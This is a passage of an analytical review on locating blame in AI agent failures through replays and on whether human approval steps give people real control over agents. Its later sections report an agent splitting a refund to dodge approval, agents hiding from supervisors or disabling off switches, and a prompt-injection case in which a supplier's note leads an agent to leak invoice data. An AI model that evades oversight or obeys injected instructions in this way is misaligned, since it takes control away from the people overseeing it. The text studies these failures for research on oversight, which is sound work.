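| 3. Calls the payment tool | It sends a voucher, so no refund | 100% |

A correct action at any of the three steps would have prevented the refund, so step 1 is at fault under the earliest-error rule. Redrawing step 2 changes the outcome but redrawing step 3 doesn't, so step 2 is the point of commitment. Someone who looks in the log for when the money left the shop will pick step 3.

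The answers serve different purposes. A developer who wants fewer mistaken refunds should make the agent open the rules. An engineer who wants to stop payments in progress should add a check at step 3. Step 2 is the best answer to the question of control, because that is where the choice of remedy was settled.

The point of commitment can also depend on how many reruns the tester does. If the agent changed its decision at step 3 in 2 percent of runs, 20 reruns would usually miss it, and the rule would identify step 2 as the point of commitment. Several thousand reruns would reveal the small effect, and the rule would identify step 3 instead, even though the agent was the same.

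### Two mistakes that matter only together

Sometimes a failure needs two mistakes, which is the reverse of overdetermination, where either one would be enough. Suppose an agent misreads a 90-euro refund as 900 euros, and a later step skips the check that would have caught the error. If the agent made each mistake in 30 percent of redraws, redrawing both steps would leave a wrong payment in 9 percent of runs. Together, the two mistakes therefore raise the chance of a wrong payment by 91 percentage points, from 9 to 100 percent.

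Measured separately, the two steps seem to account for more wrong payments than there are. Redrawing either step while keeping the other mistake in place cuts wrong payments from 100 to 30 percent, so the two effects of 70 points add up to 140.

Shapley shares avoid the double counting. The calculation starts with both steps redrawn and restores the mistakes one at a time. Restoring either mistake first raises wrong payments from 9 to 30 percent, an increase of 21 points, and restoring the other raises them from 30 to 100 percent, an increase of 70. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each mistake (21 + 70)/2, or 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to 91.

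Shah tested the method on an artificial model with this structure plus a third, irrelevant step. The method estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the irrelevant step. The point-of-commitment rule would assign responsibility only to the later mistake, although the two are symmetrical. These tests on simple models with known answers show that the arithmetic works, but not how well the method works on real runs with dozens of steps, which have so many combinations that a tester can only sample them.

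Shapley shares based on redraws are also smaller for mistakes the agent makes more often. Suppose the agent skips the check in 90 percent of runs instead of 30. The skipped check's share then falls to 6.5 points, while the misreading's share is 66.5. If the agent skipped the check every time, the skipped check's share would be zero, because redrawing would never repair it. Testers can use redraws to find occasional mistakes, but to find habitual ones they have to force a different action or try another model.

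### Where the chances fell

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the agent's chance of success after each step by restoring the run at that point, letting the agent continue many times, and counting the successes. A step's responsibility is the drop in that chance across the step, divided by the chance at the start.

If success in the three-step refund means that the customer doesn't get a refund, the chance of success is 70 percent at the start, 40 percent after step 1, and zero after steps 2 and 3. Step 1 lowers the chance by 30 points and step 2 by 40, so step 1 gets 43 percent of the responsibility, step 2 gets 57 percent, and step 3 gets none. A greeting at the start would also get none, because it wouldn't change the chance. Shen and colleagues use the same measurements as Shah, but they compare neighbouring steps instead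 of looking for the last one that matters.

They applied this to a coding agent, built on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, that was fixing real software bugs. They chose 47 failed runs on tasks that the agent sometimes solved, and continued each run an average of about 331 times from various points. Four OpenAI models judged the runs by reading each log and naming the first mistake. The agent's chance of success didn't fall at 66 percent of the steps the judges named, and 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 out of 10 successful runs.

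The figure of 7 in 188 may understate the judges' accuracy, because the largest drop is itself hard to locate. When Shen and colleagues simulated their procedure on curves with a known answer, it found the exact step only 28 percent of the time. A few dozen reruns can also be too few to detect small drops. The restarts are better evidence. Restarting runs at the points identified by measurement would raise the expected success rate from 44 to 57 percent, while restarting at the judges' steps would lower it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the judges would also interrupt runs that were going well. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39 percent of the time, against an estimated 26 percent if it had carried on.

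In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over many steps, and no single step accounted for half the loss. In those runs, there is no good answer to which step caused the failure. When one drop stood out, it usually came early, before the agent had edited any code, and often at a step where it only read something. The agent had adopted a wrong idea about the bug, which led to the visible mistakes.

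### A placebo for repairs

An agent that fails once may succeed on a second attempt without any help, so a successful replay doesn't prove that the correction worked. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) have a model read a failed run and propose a replacement action at one step. They restore the run, insert that action, and let the original agent continue five times. As a placebo, they do the same with the agent's own action at that step, then subtract the placebo's success rate from the replacement's.

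The subtraction matters because replaying the agent's own action at a random step, the placebo, led to success 27.7 percent of the time. Without it, a diagnosis would get credit for those recoveries. Canale and Soulis also remove free-text explanations so that the diagnosing model can't pass the solution to the agent.

The tasks simulated the back office of an online shop and involved refunds, recalls and damaged stock. Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models across 62 failures, with an improvement of 51.3 percentage points. No difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

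In one failure, the agent calculated a customer's compensation for late deliveries but sent an inadequate email. Most of the models rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one with the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund amount one step earlier, and the agent then had no successes, compared with three with the placebo.

This approach also makes it less effective to always blame the last step, a strategy that works on older benchmarks. Naagarajan and Streif, cited by Canale and Soulis, found that it was right 67 to 96 percent of the time on the benchmarks they examined. When Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1 points.

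The same model did worse when it had to supervise a run in progress without knowing whether the run would fail, with its interventions improving success by 30.6 points on the same failures. Three other models showed no clear difference in performance between explaining a failure afterwards and preventing it.

Canale and Soulis point out that a repair can work without revealing the cause. At the shop, blocking the payment at step 3 would repair the run completely, but the manager would not learn from it why the agent had chosen a refund.

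The best repair also depends on which model finishes the run. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) compared repairs for a small agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in simulated household tasks. In one failed run, sending the agent to the fridge helped it most at the first step. The same action helped the larger Qwen2.5-14B most at step 20, because the larger model could already succeed from the start without help. Across 60 failures, choosing repairs based on the larger model's reruns instead of the small agent's own lowered the small agent's success rate by 25 percentage points. A company that replays an old accident with a newer model may therefore find a step that matters only to the newer model.

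### Checking that the replay is the same run

All these methods assume that the tester has restored the earlier step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this assumption in November 2026, replacing the language model with a fixed script so that the model could not cause any differences. The script called tools that sometimes failed at random. The researchers saved 24 states and confirmed that the restored copies matched them byte for byte.

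The continuations still differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 states when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved copies recorded the environment but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, so a restored run restarted the sequence and had different tool failures. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position too, all 24 states matched.

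The error was easy to miss. Five restored copies of each state always matched, so a tester who compared only the copies would have found nothing wrong. The task's final result never differed either, because the script retried each call until it succeeded. Nobody has yet measured how often such differences would change the conclusion about a real agent, which might respond to a failed call by trying something else.

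Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that researchers publish a replay certificate, a measured rate at which restored runs match the original when nobody has changed anything. They found no such certificate for any of the replay methods they reviewed, including Shah's. Restored runs must match the original exactly to support a claim about what would have happened in a particular run, but a claim about how often the agent fails requires only matching failure rates.

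Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed agent runs in an old collection, without any model making new decisions. With the recorded settings, 42 reruns matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random number generator before each interaction, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without the reset were harmless differences in printed text, such as the expiry time of a login token. When Liu and Lu compared only the databases and test results, the difference in matches with and without the reset shrank from 26 runs to 4.

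Even a rerun that passes every check can still differ in a way that matters later. In one case, two reruns had the same output, database and test results, but repeated logins had produced 20 different tokens in the first and the same token each time in the second. Liu and Lu then had both runs log out of one session and try to add to a playlist using an earlier token. The first run succeeded, but the second failed because logging out had cancelled its only token. A tester who changed an action at that point could easily have blamed the change for the failure.

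### The missing user

Nearly all of these studies look for the responsible step only among the agent's own. Jin and colleagues consider only model actions as candidates, and Shen and colleagues start their curve after the task has been set. Holding the user's instruction fixed in this way is reasonable for debugging, but it leaves out the person whose control is in question.

Replays can still provide some evidence about that person. In version 1, the employee typed "refund order 114 in full". An obedient agent would issue the refund in every rerun, whichever step the tester redrew, so no step is a point of commitment. The outcome was settled before the agent began. In version 2, only 30 percent of complete reruns end in a refund. In version 3, where she asked the agent to "keep customers from leaving", very few reruns would pay 900 euros on order 114. These rates are a practical measure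 of how sufficient her message was to produce the refund.

The earliest-error rule doesn't capture this difference. Even in version 1, a tester could insert "ask the employee whether she is sure" at the agent's first step, and she might then cancel the refund. The rule would then count the agent's failure to question a clear order as the decisive error, even though the employee was using the agent as a tool.

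A refund in every rerun doesn't prove that the employee determined the outcome, because the developer's standing instructions and the habits the model learned in training also stay the same in every rerun. An agent that refunds every complaint would repeat the refund each time too. To separate the employee's contribution from those other influences, the tester has to change her message.

Farzaneh and colleagues did this in January 2026, using a causal model that starts at the user's prompt, one step earlier than the others. At the shop, the tester would keep that afternoon's random numbers and records and edit the employee's message. In version 1, changing the order number redirects the money, as before.

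In version 3, the tester could change "keep customers from leaving" to "stop customers from leaving". The agent might well pick a different customer, because small changes in wording can change a model's output. The payment would then depend on the employee's exact words, but she wouldn't control it, since she couldn't know which wording led to which customer. Lewis's condition for control requires the outcome to follow what she wants. So the tester should change what the message asks for and check that the result changes to match.

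Longer conversations are harder to replay. Suppose in a rerun of version 2 the agent asks the employee, "Refund or voucher?" It didn't ask her that in the original run, so the log has no answer. Some tests use another language model to play the user, but that model may answer differently than she would. The tester could ask her now, but she knows how the first run ended, which could affect her answer.

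## Does an approval step give a person control?

A shop that distrusts its agent doesn't have to wait for a bad refund and then replay the run. It can add an approval step, so that no refund goes out until the employee clicks "approve". With P for her approval, the refund equation becomes

R = U and A and P

Setting P to 0 stops the refund in all three versions, so her approval passes the but-for test for every payment the agent makes. It would also pass if she clicked without reading or had written a script to click for her. The result depends only on how the payment tool works, so it does not show that she controls the payments. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) likewise warns that an available takeover button does not prove effective control.

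### A thousand requests

Suppose the employee reviews 1,000 refund requests in a month, and 50 of them are harmful because the customer has no valid claim. She refuses 12 requests.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 50 | 950 |
| Approved | 48 | 940 |
| Refused | 2 | 10 |
| Refusal rate | 4% | 1% |

None of the 988 payments would have gone through without her approval, but she approved harmful requests almost as often as harmless ones. She refused 4 percent of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Even that difference may be luck, because someone who refused 12 requests at random would refuse two or more harmful ones about 12 percent of the time.

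An approval step meets only half of Lewis's 1973 standard for control. It makes the outcome depend on the approver's decision, but it doesn't ensure that she decides according to the outcome she wants. To test whether she does, we have to change the request and see whether her decision changes.

Both refusal rates matter because an employee who refused everything would catch all 50 harmful requests but also block 950 good refunds. Her two rates would be equal, as they would be if she approved everything or tossed a coin.

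### Planting bad requests

Ordinary logs seldom show which requests were harmful. A high approval rate doesn't settle the matter either, since a perfect reviewer of these 1,000 requests would approve 95 percent of them. A tester can find out more by planting cases:

1. Write some requests that the reviewer has good reason to refuse, and make sure she could discover the reason.
2. Mix them into her normal work, rarely enough that she doesn't come to expect them, and use a dummy payment tool.
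3. Compare how often she refuses the planted requests with how often she refuses harmless ones.

Anthropic ran a large test of this kind on its coding agent, Claude Code, which at the time asked users for permission before running many commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes 1,053 paid testers who believed they were in an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more earlier prompts. A classifier model that checks each command before it runs blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

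The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic also published the result while making the classifier the default. But its usage data give the result some support. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, and 62 percent of users have turned the prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Reviewers did much better in two smaller studies. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers make 960 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 scripted actions, in sessions averaging about 11 minutes. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or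 buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Who reviewed, and how | Refused when they should have | Refused when they should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, ordinary prompt | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log of the agent's steps | 67.5% | 12.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 75.8% | 14.2% |
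| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 5.9% |

The most likely reason for the difference is how often bad requests came up. Half of the requests in one study and more than a third in the other were bad, so participants soon learned to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request, after a run of routine prompts, which is closer to a normal working day.

An action labeled "should have refused" may also be one the reviewer wanted. In Yan's study, 88 percent of the people who reviewed every action let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many of these reviewers may have been glad of it. If so, they exercised control by approving it. A planted case tests control best when the reviewer would agree, on reflection, that she should have refused.

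Yan also had 35 participants set a rule in advance, "allow", "ask" or "never", for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put the decision off until the action came up, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the assistant asked about. Only 40 percent of the overreach was blocked in this group, yet they reported feeling as much in control as the other participants, which suggests that such reports are poor evidence of actual control.

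### Letting a classifier approve

If people refuse so few requests, the shop might let a classifier approve them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test in which the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases where the agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The classifier's instructions contain a rough test for delegated autonomy, which is to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. If a user types "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the closest name, the classifier should block the cancellation, because the user never named that job. By the same rule, it would allow a refund if the user had typed "refund order 114 in full", but not if the agent had decided on the refund after being told to "keep customers from leaving". In most of the misses that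 Anthropic examined, the classifier identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission for it.

With a classifier in place, payments no longer require the employee's click, so she fails a but-for test that she used to pass. She may still have more control than before. On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, control depends on whether the whole system responds to her reasons, and a classifier that stops most of the payments she would object to does that better than she did by clicking.

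### Why reviewers stop looking

*Let the Agent Do It?*, an interview and survey study, found that how closely software practitioners watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how far they trust the agent, and on time and fatigue (*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) was about permission decisions in general, so it offers no refusal rates). Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, blame the design of the agents. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

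- An agent's user has to pursue her own goal and supervise the agent at the same time.
- The agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than she can read them, so she falls back on quick judgments and approves out of habit.
- Because she does less of the work herself, she gradually loses the skill she would need to spot a mistake.
- Developers may then train new models on her careless approvals, which would teach the models that those actions were fine.

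The third step comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), the idea that the better a machine works, the less prepared its operator is when it fails.

The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's test fits the second step well. It can't support the third, since nobody loses a skill in one session. Most of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite for skill loss comes from other kinds of automation and AI use. The fourth step is a warning about what could happen. The remedies they propose include deliberate friction at important moments, interfaces that help people recover their grasp of what the agent is doing, and staff rotation. However, friction slows decisions. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 16 seconds with an ordinary prompt and 33 with the summary of consequences.

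### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer can miss a bad refund for several reasons. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Is it counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | Yes: if she refused, the payment would not go out |
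| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | No, though a planted case can reveal a lack of it |
| Self-control | She can decide on any available course and would follow it through | Partly: it concerns what she would do if she decided to refuse |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to prevent the harm | No |

The causal power condition rules out what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work. It is also the only condition that the but-for test checks. Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, and that effective oversight is therefore moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. A bribed reviewer who knows that a refund is fraudulent and approves it anyway is responsible for it, but her oversight is not effective because she lacks fitting intentions.

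Passing a planted-case test requires all four conditions, so a tester can't tell from a failure which one was missing without varying one condition at a time. Hossain and colleagues varied what reviewers could see. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal, so a careful reviewer who sees an ordinary approval prompt has no reason to refuse.

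Showing reviewers the user's original restriction and a full log cut their approvals of unsafe requests from 55 to 32.5 percent. Adding a sentence that connected the relevant steps cut approvals to 24.2 percent, though this further drop could be chance. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, the sentence made no difference, and reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with or without it.

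Control also depends on having enough time. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave people 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They could change any mark, and presumably wanted to correct the wrong ones, but they didn't have time to work out which those were.

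### Errors a second look would not have caught

Many systems ask a person only when the AI is unsure. The shop's agent might pay routine refunds itself and flag doubtful ones for the employee. If it pays a bad refund on its own, how much did the failure to ask contribute to the mistake?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, answer by comparing the system with one in which a person decides every case. An error is avoidable if the person, deciding alone, would have got the case right. It is inevitable if she would have made the same mistake. They also record whether the AI flagged the case:

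| Error | Who is responsible | Number in the X-ray test |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 73 |
| Inevitable, flagged | The person who decided | 2 |
| Inevitable, not flagged | The AI and whoever designed the flagging | 83 |

The numbers come from a system that checked chest X-rays for pneumonia. A weak image classifier decided the cases it was confident about and passed the rest to a stronger classifier, which stood in for a doctor. This made the counterfactual easy to test, because the researchers could run the stronger classifier on every image. Nobody can do that with a real doctor, who may also judge differently when she knows that the AI has already assessed the image.

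The 83 unflagged, inevitable errors are more than half of the total. Flagging them would have changed nothing, so the AI's failure to flag them does not pass the but-for test, just as the hospital's negligence did not in *Barnett*. Qi and colleagues admit that holding the AI responsible for these errors seems counterintuitive. They still hold it responsible because they judge it by a standard of good conduct, under which it should always consider that asking a person might help.

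Their own numbers support that standard. The AI made 156 errors without flagging them, and a second opinion would have prevented 73, or 47 percent. When the AI decided not to ask, it couldn't know whether a second opinion would prevent an error. Chockler and Halpern's marksmen carry some blame for a similar reason, since none of them knew whose rifle was loaded. But this judges the AI's behavior given what it could know. It would be misleading to conclude that the missing flag caused the 83 wrong diagnoses that a second opinion would not have prevented.

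The scheme also does not cover avoidable errors that the AI flagged. Suppose the agent asks the employee about a doubtful refund and recommends paying it, and she agrees, although she would have refused if she had seen only the complaint. This is the typical way an approval step fails. It could not happen in the X-ray test because the stronger classifier's answer did not depend on the weaker one's.

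### An agent that expects a refusal

The tests so far hold the requests fixed and vary only the reviewer's answers. But an agent that learns about the approval step may change what it requests.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) studies overrides in reinforcement learning. In the standard model, whatever action the agent chooses happens. The paper adds an override rule that gives the probability of each action happening, given the situation and the agent's policy. The agent may then end up taking a different action from the one it intended.

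Take an agent that scores 10 points when a 900-euro refund goes through and nothing when the employee refuses it. It can also split the refund into two payments of 450 euros, which fall below the limit for approval and earn 8 points. If she refuses large refunds with probability q, asking for one is worth

10 × (1 − q)

on average. Once q is above 0.2, splitting pays better. An agent trained simply to maximise its total score will learn to split, and the employee will never see the refund.

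Langlois and Everitt describe two ways an agent can avoid overrides. It can choose actions that don't trigger them, as in the split refund, or steer towards situations where overrides are less likely, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to fool the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

Some training methods don't have this effect. Q-learning estimates an action's value only from the times it was carried out, and assumes that the agent will be free to take the best action next time. The 900-euro refund therefore keeps its value of 10 however often the employee refuses it, so the agent keeps requesting it. Langlois and Everitt prove that such an agent ends up with the policy it would have had without any overrides. Another method, Sarsa, ignores overrides in one version and takes them into account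 in another. These results concern what an agent learns from being overridden, but a language model agent can read in its instructions that refunds over 500 euros need approval, and plan accordingly.

A veto can therefore shape what an agent does without anyone using it. If the agent offers vouchers because it expects the employee to refuse large refunds, her preferences are guiding it as she wants, although she never clicks "refuse", much as the coasting driver guides a car he doesn't need to steer. If it splits the refunds instead, her refusal rate is still zero and her veto still shapes its behaviour, but against her wishes.

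Planted cases can't separate the two, because they test only how she handles the requests that reach her. A tester could instead tell the agent that the approval step is gone, as in the adaptation test, and see how its proposals change. A switch from vouchers to large refunds would suggest her veto had been working, while a switch from split refunds to single ones would show that the agent had been avoiding it.

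In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues diagram this kind of system with the human override as a chance variable between the agent's decision and its result. That is enough for studying how the agent responds, but it leaves out how the reviewer decides, so a thoughtful reviewer and a coin toss would look the same in the diagram.

### Blame without control

The employee's name appears in the log beside each of the 48 harmful refunds she approved. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a nominal overseer protects the system and the company behind it by taking the blame for an accident. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them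 the means to prevent it.

People asked to approve an action may notice when they have no meaningful choice. In an experiment about a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that overseers without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. The approval log alone would not show that difference.

A person who rarely refuses requests can still have control. Imagine a second employee who reviews the same 1,000 requests and refuses 45 of the 50 harmful ones and 5 of the 950 harmless ones. She approves 95 percent of requests and her colleague approves almost 99 percent, so their approval rates look similar. But she refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and only about half a percent of harmless ones, and few people would deny that she controls which bad refunds the shop pays.

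Some users of agents may be moving towards this kind of selective control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when it matters, which may be right. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and 17 percent of interruptions were because the agent was slow or doing too much. Nobody planted dangerous actions in these sessions, so the data don't show whether users would interrupt the actions that most needed stopping.

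Even well-aimed refusal gives a person less control than using a tool does. In version 3, the employee can refuse the refund on order 114, but she can't pick order 115 by refusing, because the agent chooses what to propose. With eight open orders and four possible remedies for each, an agent that proposed the 32 options in random order would take 16.5 attempts on average to reach the one she had in mind.

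She would have more say if the agent asked her earlier. Claude Code sometimes presents a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 percent of these plans, compared with 3 percent of requests to run a single command. Some of those rejections must be ordinary requests for changes rather than attempts to prevent harm. But asking for changes to a plan would let her choose the customer and the remedy, which the agent has already chosen by the time it asks her to approve a payment.
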